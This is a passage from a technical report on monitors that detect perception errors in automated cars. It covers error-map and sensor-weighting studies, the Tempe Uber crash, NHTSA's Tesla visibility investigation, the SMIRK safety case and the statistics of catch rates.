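The effect on individual road users was larger. The share of correct pixels rose by at least ten percentage points for 232 of them and fell by at least ten for 68. In one image, the segmentation network had missed most of a group of construction workers, and the correction added a patch labelled pedestrian where they stood. In another, the classifier mistook round lights at a construction site for wheels and added a bicycle that did not exist.

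Kuhn also trained a small network to convert the predicted labels and their softmax scores directly into the human labels. On Cityscapes, it raised mIoU from 72.1% to 72.6% but slightly worsened results for people, riders and bicycles. The gain was larger on heavily compressed images, where mIoU rose from 11.3% to 19.9%. However, that correction network was useful only for the compression it had trained on. It lowered mIoU from 72.1% to 49.5% on uncompressed images.

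These small gains on clear images are consistent with the argument that detecting a wrong label is easier than finding the right one. A planner could still use a flagged region without a corrected label, for example by keeping the vehicle away from it.

### Lowering the weight of a doubtful sensor

If low sun blinds the camera, a car can rely more on its lidar. Kuhn tested this with AVOD, an object detector that combines features from both sensors. A separate monitor for each sensor estimates how well the detector would perform with that sensor alone. With P for this estimate and F for the features, the combined features are

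F = (P_camera × F_camera + P_lidar × F_lidar) / (P_camera + P_lidar)

If the camera scores 0.2 and the lidar 0.8, the lidar gets 80% of the weight. On KITTI, the average overlap between detected and real objects rose from 78.7% to 82.3%, which Kuhn reports as a relative improvement of 4.6%. On the 171 scans where the monitor predicted that the lidar would do poorly, the overlap rose from 57.1% to 66.8%.

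For objects of moderate difficulty, the detector's 3D average precision rose from 70.6% to 79.1% for cars but fell from 48.9% to 47.6% for cyclists. Kuhn attributes the drop to lidar receiving more weight because it is better overall, even though its sparse points represent small objects poorly. Each sensor has a single weight for the whole scene, so the system cannot favor the lidar for a truck and the camera for a cyclist.

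The formula also discards information about how bad the situation is, because two sensors that both score 0.1 get the same equal weights as two that both score 0.9. This is a problem because the sensors often fail together. On the images where the monitor predicted poor camera performance, the lidar-only detector's overlap also fell, from 73.3% to 57.8%. The car would need a separate alarm for cases where both sensors do poorly.

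As an alternative, Kuhn ran a full detector for each sensor and used its confidence as the weight. This improved detection more, but processing each scene took 1.07 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres. Processing took 0.43 seconds with the introspective monitors and 0.37 seconds without any monitoring.

### Predicting disengagements

Kuhn also predicted system-level failures, using BMW test drives on roads around Munich. The final dataset contained 2,624 disengagements and as many randomly chosen sequences of normal driving, each ten seconds long. Kuhn averaged the outputs of three networks, which estimated the risk of a disengagement from the car's motion, its camera images and its planned paths, but not from an error map.

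Each prediction used three seconds of data, so the earliest came seven seconds before the disengagement. At that point, the combined monitor predicted over 86% of the disengagements, with a false positive rate below 15%. Its accuracy over the whole period was 89.1%, compared with 85.1% for camera images alone.

In this test, half of the sequences ended in a disengagement, but on the road such sequences are rare. Suppose a car has one disengagement an hour. With 360 ten-second sequences in that hour, a false positive rate of 15% would produce 54 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would be correct. The monitor may also partly recognise difficult situations rather than failures. On average, the cars in the recordings began to brake harder about six seconds before a disengagement, and they were more often turning left.

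Seven seconds may be too short for a person who has not been watching the road, but it is enough for a gentle stop. A car braking at 2 m/s² stops from 50 km/h in 6.9 seconds and 48 metres. Kuhn suggests switching to a more cautious driving function when the risk passes a threshold and then checking whether the risk falls, but leaves this for future work.

### Switching to another perception channel

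A car can also switch its perception software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture with two monitors and a simpler fallback.

The first monitor compares the objects detected by several neural networks, such as one that uses the camera and one that uses lidar. It considers only objects within a safe zone around the car, and the size of this zone depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the networks' outputs differ too much on an object's class, distance or size, a voting step excludes the network that differs from the majority.

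The second monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar objects or behaviour. If it finds any, the car is supposed to switch to a fallback that uses no neural networks. The fallback groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them with fixed geometric rules, such as a rectangle for a vehicle and a cylinder for a pedestrian. It might not recognise a person lying on the road as a pedestrian, but detecting that something is there may be enough for a planner.

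Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors separately with a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, the lidar network reported no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was a real obstacle. However, the voting step could not have determined which network to trust, because two networks that disagree have no majority.

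In the other test, a person lay on the ground ahead of the car. The second monitor flagged the person as unfamiliar, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception network on the recorded scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The retrained network was tested on the same kind of scene, so the test does not show whether it would recognise someone lying in a different position or place. Retraining also removes a safeguard, because the car now depends on the perception network to recognise the person every time.

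The evaluation was qualitative and gave no rates of missed errors or false alarms. In both tests the response was an emergency stop, and Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. The tests therefore suggest that the monitors' basic function works, but they do not show that the car could continue safely on the simpler channel.

### Acting on the most dangerous plausible state

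*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the perception output continuously, whereas the responses so far start with an alarm or a risk score. The system keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. At each step, a second network produces a set of states that could have led to the current perception output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the perception output is a gap of 30 metres but the true gap could plausibly be 22 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

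Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under three conditions:

- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- The true state is always in the set of plausible states.
- Any control action that keeps the car safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one.

Tests of the method in the CARLA simulator covered three road shapes, six weather conditions and three steering controllers, 54 scenarios in all. The car was safe in every scenario with perfect perception, but with real perception software it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception.

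Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of the second condition. In separate test data, the true state was in the set for 91.2% of observations, so the proof did not apply to roughly one in eleven. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one steering controller, but only 12 with another and six with the third, so a carmaker could not assume that a correction tested with one controller would work as well with another.

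The third condition is plausible in these scenarios because they involve only the road and the car ahead. It can fail in traffic. Braking hard is right if the car ahead is dangerously close, but if the gap is actually large and another car is following closely, it can cause a rear-end collision.

### When braking on a false alarm is dangerous

Kuhn expected the nonexistent bicycle at the construction site to do little more than slow the car down. But slowing down can cause a crash if the car brakes hard and another car is following closely. For example, if two cars are travelling 14 metres apart at 50 km/h and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 m/s², it stops in about 12 metres. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the second car needs 33 metres to stop but has only 26, so it hits the first. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the driver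 behind can stop in time.

A designer can use gentle braking for uncertain alarms and reserve emergency braking for when the evidence is strong or the distance is very short. Even a gentle stop can be dangerous in places such as a motorway lane or a level crossing. Some evaluation methods now account for such consequences of braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates both missed and falsely detected objects by the avoidance effort they cause, so a false object in the car's path counts for more than one the car would never reach.

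The threshold should reflect these costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the harm from failing to brake for a real danger, and B the harm from braking for nothing. Braking causes less expected harm if

p > B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times as large as B, the car should brake when p exceeds 1%. If a car close behind makes unnecessary braking 11 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 10%.

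This rule requires a calibrated probability of danger, which a predicted error map does not provide directly. A pixel can have a high probability of error because the network may have confused a wall with a fence, but that confusion is no reason to brake.

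## Two investigations of cars on the road: Tempe in 2018 and Tesla's visibility warnings

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software delayed emergency braking by one second, a design influenced by fear of false alarms. In 2024, US regulators began to investigate whether Tesla's cars detect poor visibility and warn the driver in time. No public evidence shows that either company used a pixel-level monitor, so the two cases do not test the methods described so far, but they show which signs of trouble preceded real crashes and how early a monitor would have had to react.

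### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 72 km/h at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent accident investigator, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

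| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
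| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal and was treated as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software did not use the object's earlier positions. The woman had been walking across the road for several seconds, but after most label changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software wrongly predicted that she would move along the left lane like a vehicle or a cyclist.

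The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" from one moment to the next.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible and the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because a false alarm could cause an extreme manoeuvre. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay,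 the software could brake hard only if doing so would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The delay probably made little difference to the speed of impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started to brake at once, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because under Uber's braking limits the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach full force. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. To stop in time under the original limits, the car had to start braking about 42 metres away, a little over two seconds before impact, so a useful alarm had to come before the software recognised the emergency.

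### The operator

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

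The car had some self-monitoring, which could end automated driving after a sensor error or a fault in data recording. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The system reported no fault on the final approach because these checks did not cover a pedestrian with the wrong label. If the operator had again needed three seconds to respond, she would have needed an alert about four seconds before impact to stop the car in time.

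### Checking labels from frame to frame

The repeated label changes were the clearest sign that something was wrong. Varghese, Bayzidi and colleagues (2020) designed a check that measures such changes in a segmentation network's output without human labels, described in *Unsupervised Temporal Consistency Metric for Video Segmentation in Highly-Automated Driving*. It shifts the previous label map to line up with the current image, as Smith and Ferrie did with earlier video frames. It then computes the IoU between the shifted map and the current one for each class and averages the results. A low average means the labels changed more than the movement can explain.

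Suppose a person covers 400 pixels and the network labels them "bicycle" in both images. If the two regions share 380 pixels after the shift, the consistency is 380 / 420, or 0.90. If the network instead labelled the person "car" in the previous image and there is no other bicycle in view, the consistency of "bicycle" is 0. This lowers the average over 19 classes by only about 0.05, so an engineer trying to find the person would have to look at the individual pixels whose labels changed.

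Uber's software labelled tracked objects, so a check could have counted the label changes for each one. A rule requiring three changes in two seconds would have raised an alarm about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was 72 metres away. The car could then have stopped with about 30 metres to spare. Even if it had braked gently, at 2 m/s², it would have reached the crossing point almost a second later than it did and at 38 km/h, and the woman might already have left its path.

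However, it is easy to choose a rule that fits a known crash. Labels may also switch for distant signs, bushes and parked bicycles, and each could cause a false alarm. Uber's cars had driven the 18-kilometre Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the rule had raised one false alarm every 10 kilometres, it would have raised about 90,000 over those trips.

The check also would not have corrected the label or predicted that the woman would cross. If the software had labelled her "vehicle" in every frame, the labels would have been consistent, and the predicted path would have continued along the left lane. An alarm would not have helped either if the software had still waited one second to respond and had not alerted the operator.

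### Other signals in the Tempe data

The woman's movement was evidence of the software's error, whatever label it gave her. Judging by the lane widths, she walked roughly nine metres between the first detection and the impact, at about 1.6 metres per second. Each time the software predicted that she would stay still, the next second of measurements showed her moving. A monitor could have compared her predicted and measured positions and raised an alarm when the gap kept growing. This would have required no new sensor, because the system was already tracking her continuously.

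A monitor that used only camera images would have had much less time. The radar had detected the woman from 107 metres, but in the forward camera's recording she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was some 38 metres away. That was slightly too late to stop under Uber's braking limits. The street was not as dark as it looks in the recordings. In a test under the same lighting a few days later, a police officer in the car could see a person at the roadside from 194 metres.

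Uber corrected the path prediction instead of adding a monitor for it. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and it treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a single 1.6-kilometre loop.

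The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection. Still, the result suggests that a simpler system could have prevented the death without detecting any error in Uber's labels.

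### Tesla: detecting that the cameras are degraded

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced what regulators call a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and alert the driver. Unlike a pixel-level monitor, this system assesses viewing conditions rather than the labels assigned to pixels.

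The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its summaries of both stages are titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The number of vehicles under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, and the number of crashes from four to nine. One person died and another was injured. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

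The alleged defect is a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until "immediately before the crash occurred". The agency writes that the data "raise concerns", so these are not yet final findings.

A late warning can be almost as useless as none. At 100 km/h, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 metres to stop, so a warning about a stationary obstacle has to come at least 3.2 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has stopped watching the road would need longer.

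NHTSA adds that Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, in each of which FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Comparing successive frames might show that a vehicle had disappeared from the output, but it could not reveal one that was never detected, so a separate assessment of the viewing conditions is useful.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but Tesla did not expect it to matter in the other six. Even an effect on those three would not necessarily have prevented them.

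The nine cases are all crashes and exclude drivers who received a timely warning and braked, so they don't show that the updated monitor catches a third of all dangerous situations. The list would be the same whether the original system had failed in nine of ten dangerous situations or in nine of 10,000. The number of failures is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

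### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

The agency requested the missing figures on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla, among other things, for

- the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives of two versions of the detection system, with the threshold of each;
- the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust in the data used to train and test them;
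- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its detection, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement;
- the poor-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise;
- any changes made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and their effect on the rate of missed detections.

With the four counts, NHTSA could calculate recall, precision and the false positive rate. It would still need separate figures for each condition, because a good average can hide many misses in light haze. The surgical study by Pham and colleagues showed this for mild image damage. The time intervals matter because a correct detection half a second before a crash would still count as a true positive.

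In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. Such a change leaves the detector's recall the same but can reduce the share of detections that lead a driver to act, because a driver looking away from the screen won't notice a message without a chime.

NHTSA also asks about the cameras. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its system. If the technique gives the perception software better images, fewer situations will require a warning. But a threshold set for the older images may be wrong, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its thresholds. The agency also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the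 limits of a camera-only system. Fog or glare can impair several cameras at once, and a car without radar or lidar has no other kind of sensor to compare them with.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. TTNews reported that the company did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News when the agency escalated the case in March, and that an engineering analysis can be the basis for a recall.

Unlike the Uber and Tesla cars, which relied on a person at the wheel, Waymo's driverless cars have nobody to warn. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of them after 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company is keeping the cars off freeways until it has a final remedy. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the cause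 as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and links to the recall filing as the source of those words. It is unclear from this wording whether any monitor had detected a problem.

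## A monitor inside a published safety case: SMIRK

SMIRK is a research system that brakes when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Its developers published its error counts, code, data and full safety argument, whereas NHTSA had to ask Tesla for the error counts of its detection system. RISE, a Swedish research institute, and several engineering companies built SMIRK to work out what a safety case for a neural network has to contain. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the result. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say nobody should use it in a real car. Its monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data and does not predict errors pixel by pixel. But the published figures show how much a safety argument can depend on a monitor, and what drawbacks the monitor has.

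### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual notation. The main claim is at the top, and engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test report. They also record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. A simplified version of SMIRK's tree follows.

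| Part | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Claim | The component that recognises pedestrians meets its safety requirements |
| Context | Country roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian |
| Assumption | The earlier hazard analysis led to the right requirements |
| Argument | There are two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing, and the component meets the requirements for both |
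| Evidence | Results on test images that the developers had not used |

If the assumption is wrong, the main claim can be false even if every test passed. *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022) states another large assumption, that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the general automotive safety standard. It gives no assurance for external tools.

The tree follows AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Ordinary software has a written specification with which testers can compare its behaviour. A neural network learns from examples, so the training data take over part of the specification's role, and the safety case has to cover them too. AMLAS has six stages:

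1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Translate them into measurable requirements, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Train the network and record the reasons for each design decision.
5. Test it on data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the full system, test it again and plan how to monitor it in use.

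Each stage has a template argument with blanks for the project's details. For SMIRK, a small system with a single task, the six stages required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK assists a driver, who remains in charge of the car. Its operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h, or stands still. A person lying on the road is outside this domain. The system works as follows:

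1. A radar detects an object. If the car would reach it in less than four seconds, the next steps begin.
2. An object detector, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the current camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the detected object resembles the training images.
4. A set of fixed rules rejects implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

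The monitor in step 3 runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, so it can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone but can't make the car brake for a person YOLOv5 has missed.

Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake when that happens. They chose this design because the driver has no chance to counteract the car braking hard for nothing. When the monitor rejects a detection, SMIRK leaves the driver in control. A driverless car could not use the same design safely, because nobody could brake for a pedestrian the monitor had wrongly rejected.

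### The out-of-distribution check

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. SMIRK's autoencoder reduces each cut-out of a detected object to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size. Because it has learned to restore only the kinds of image it trained on, it should restore unfamiliar objects less well. With x for the n original pixel values and r for the restored ones, the error is

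E = [(x_1 − r_1)² + (x_2 − r_2)² + … + (x_n − r_n)²] / n

The monitor rejects the detection if E is above 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object on the road barely changed the reconstruction error, because most of that error came from the background. They then gave it only the area around the detected object, stretched to a fixed shape. At close range the monitor still could not separate pedestrians from other objects, probably because few training images showed anything that close. SMIRK therefore does not use the monitor within 10 metres.

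Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. This prevents a cone from triggering the brakes after several correct rejections. But a single wrong rejection can also disable emergency braking for a real person.

### Test results

The simulator supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes, which represented objects other than pedestrians. The team divided these so that none appeared in more than one dataset. They trained YOLOv5 and the autoencoder on images of a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and a man in business clothes; the development data also contained a cylinder. The final test used a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. Engineers who had not developed the network ran this test on 208,884 images, of which 158,066 were within the required range of 80 metres.

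| | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | YOLOv5 with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | – | 330 | 23 |
| False positives per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | – | 210 | 2,972 |
| Share missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor reduced false positives by a factor of 14 but increased missed pedestrians by the same factor. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, and it does meet the limits in the table. However, their written requirement for runs of five images is stricter. Under it, 99% of runs must contain no more than one miss, so the limit for runs with more than one miss should be 1%. YOLOv5 alone easily meets that limit, but SMIRK with the monitor exceeds it.

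Most of the additional misses involved the construction worker, the only man in the final test. He appeared in 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrian images that the monitor wrongly rejected, whereas YOLOv5 had missed him in only 54 images. Presumably his clothes differed too much from those of the three pedestrian figures in the training data. In a sense the autoencoder worked as intended, because he was unfamiliar, but he was still a pedestrian the car had to avoid.

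All the wrong rejections happened within 50 metres, which matters most at lower speeds. A car travelling at less than 45 km/h is already less than 50 metres from a stationary pedestrian when it comes within four seconds of them, so the monitor would first examine the pedestrian in the range where it made these mistakes.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker in four encounters, and for none of the shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 pedestrian encounters. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and SMIRK slowed the car from 40 to 11 km/h. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and hardly slowed before the impact. The team repeated all 38 encounters with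 small random changes, again with successful results.

These tests are much easier than real road conditions. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes hardly vary, and nothing appears in them unless the team adds it. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that the non-pedestrian examples are especially unrepresentative.

### Where the argument depends on the monitor

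The safety case would fail without the monitor, because YOLOv5 alone produced twice as many false positives as the requirement allows. The claim that SMIRK does not brake unnecessarily therefore depends on the autoencoder. The safety case also uses the autoencoder in the last stage of AMLAS, as evidence that the installed system will detect faulty inputs and respond acceptably.

That evidence is weaker than it looks from the image counts. Nearly all of the 307 false positives that the monitor removed were pyramids, and the simulator produced only 16 pyramid crossings within 80 metres. Consecutive images of the same pyramid are not independent. Real roads have dogs, bins, signs and shadows, and some of them may look more like the training pedestrians than a construction worker does.

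The safety case makes no comparable use of the monitor for missed pedestrians, the more severe of the two hazards. Here the monitor adds a source of failure, because it can wrongly reject a correct detection. The argument relies on YOLOv5 being good enough for these wrong rejections to fit within the limit. A reader of the argument alone might mistake the monitor for an extra layer of protection.

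### Later work: from whole objects to pixels

Two members of the SMIRK team later tested a similar idea on real images and single pixels. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and recorded the class probabilities they gave to correctly labelled training pixels. For a new pixel labelled car, the monitor measures how far its probabilities are from those typical of correct car pixels. With o for the pixel's list of 19 probabilities, μ for the average list and S for the covariance matrix, which describes how the probabilities vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

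D = √[(o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ]

With only one probability, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If correct car pixels had an average confidence of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the pixel on the pedestrian's leg, with a confidence of 0.67, would be 5.6 standard deviations away.

Henriksson and colleagues then assumed a safety target. After the monitor rejected the most distant pixels, at least half of the pixels had to remain, and the risk, defined as one minus the IoU, had to be at most 15%. The table gives each network's coverage at 15% risk.

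| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLabV3+, MobileNetV2 | DeepLabV3+, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360 | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The networks hardly needed the monitor on Cityscapes, but on BDD100K, where they needed it most, it could reach the target only by rejecting almost the whole image. Part of the drop on BDD100K comes from different cameras and labelling rules, which Henriksson and colleagues say make the comparison unfair. But the test also favoured the monitor by trying 60 thresholds separately on each image, which a car could not do on the road. For PSPNet, stricter rejection sometimes raised the risk because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

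In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) extended the scenes in SMIRK's data from one pedestrian to groups of up to three on each side of the road, giving 104 crossing patterns. Their software converts the movements in a video into a barcode-like pattern and looks for the closest match among the 104. They suggest that a car could use this to recognise unfamiliar situations, but they tested how well it classifies recorded crossings, not whether it detects perception errors.

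### How much credit a monitor can earn

In a safety case, a monitor earns credit by reducing the risk that remains after a network makes a dangerous error. This residual risk is

P(undetected dangerous error) = P(dangerous error) × P(monitor misses it, given that error)

Suppose a network makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. If the monitor catches 90% of these errors, 1 in 10,000 encounters has an undetected error. If it catches only half of them in the conditions where the network actually fails, the rate is 1 in 2,000, five times as high.

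Both catch rates can describe the same monitor. In this constructed example, the network and the monitor both have trouble with low sun.

| | Low sun | Other conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous errors | 800 | 196 | 996 |
| Share of errors the monitor misses | 60% | 9% | 50% |
| Undetected errors | 480 | 18 | 498 |

An engineer might test the monitor by inserting artificial errors evenly into recordings of these encounters. Only 2% of the encounters would have low sun, so the monitor would catch 90% of the inserted errors. On the road, 80% of errors occur in low sun, and the monitor catches only half of all errors. Multiplying the network's error rate by the 10% missed in the test would therefore underestimate the rate of undetected errors on the road, although both measurements were correct.

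The formula also assumes that catching an error prevents harm. If the fallback works in only 80% of the cases the monitor catches, the risk of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,600. A fallback can come too late, as in Tempe, where Uber's emergency braking began with a one-second delay. The monitor's own mistakes can also add risk, as they did in SMIRK when it wrongly rejected pedestrians.

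### Why a network and its monitor fail together

Shared training data is one likely cause. If none of the training images show a low sun, the network has not learned to label such scenes, and a monitor trained on the same images has not learned how the network fails in them. Labelling mistakes can have the same effect. If annotators regularly marked children on scooters as cyclists, the network would learn the wrong label and the error maps would record it as correct.

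A shared encoder, as in Kuhn's design, creates a more direct dependence. If it converts a pedestrian's dark coat and a dark car door into the same features, no threshold can make the monitor flag the coat and accept the door. An engineer therefore can't treat the outputs of the two decoders as independent evidence in a safety case.

Dependence can also help the monitor. An introspective model trains on the network's mistakes, so it may catch a larger share of those than of errors inserted at random. Finding out requires measuring the catch rate on the network's real failures, under the conditions in which they occur.

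### How many failures a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, an engineer must test it on about 300 independent dangerous errors and find that it catches them all. A monitor that missed 1% would catch n such errors in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

| Claim: the monitor misses fewer than | Failures needed, all caught | Failures needed, one missed |
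|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

By the same calculation, the 16 pyramid crossings would show only that SMIRK's monitor misses fewer than about 17% of such cases, even if all 16 had produced a false positive and counted as independent. They would give no evidence about other objects.

Collecting 299 failures becomes harder as the network improves. An engineer needs about 300,000 labelled encounters if the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000, and about 300 million if it makes one in a million. A simulator can produce failures faster, but engineers must also show in the safety case that these resemble failures on the road. Old failures lose much of their value as evidence once engineers retrain the network. Paterson and colleagues describe monitoring that keeps such evidence valid throughout a system's life as an open problem.

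### The case for a simpler second channel

An alternative is to pair the network with a channel simple enough to analyse completely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied systems that pair a complex channel with a simple one. The complex channel, A, presumably contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and thoroughly analysed that they can plausibly claim it has no faults. In the basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state.

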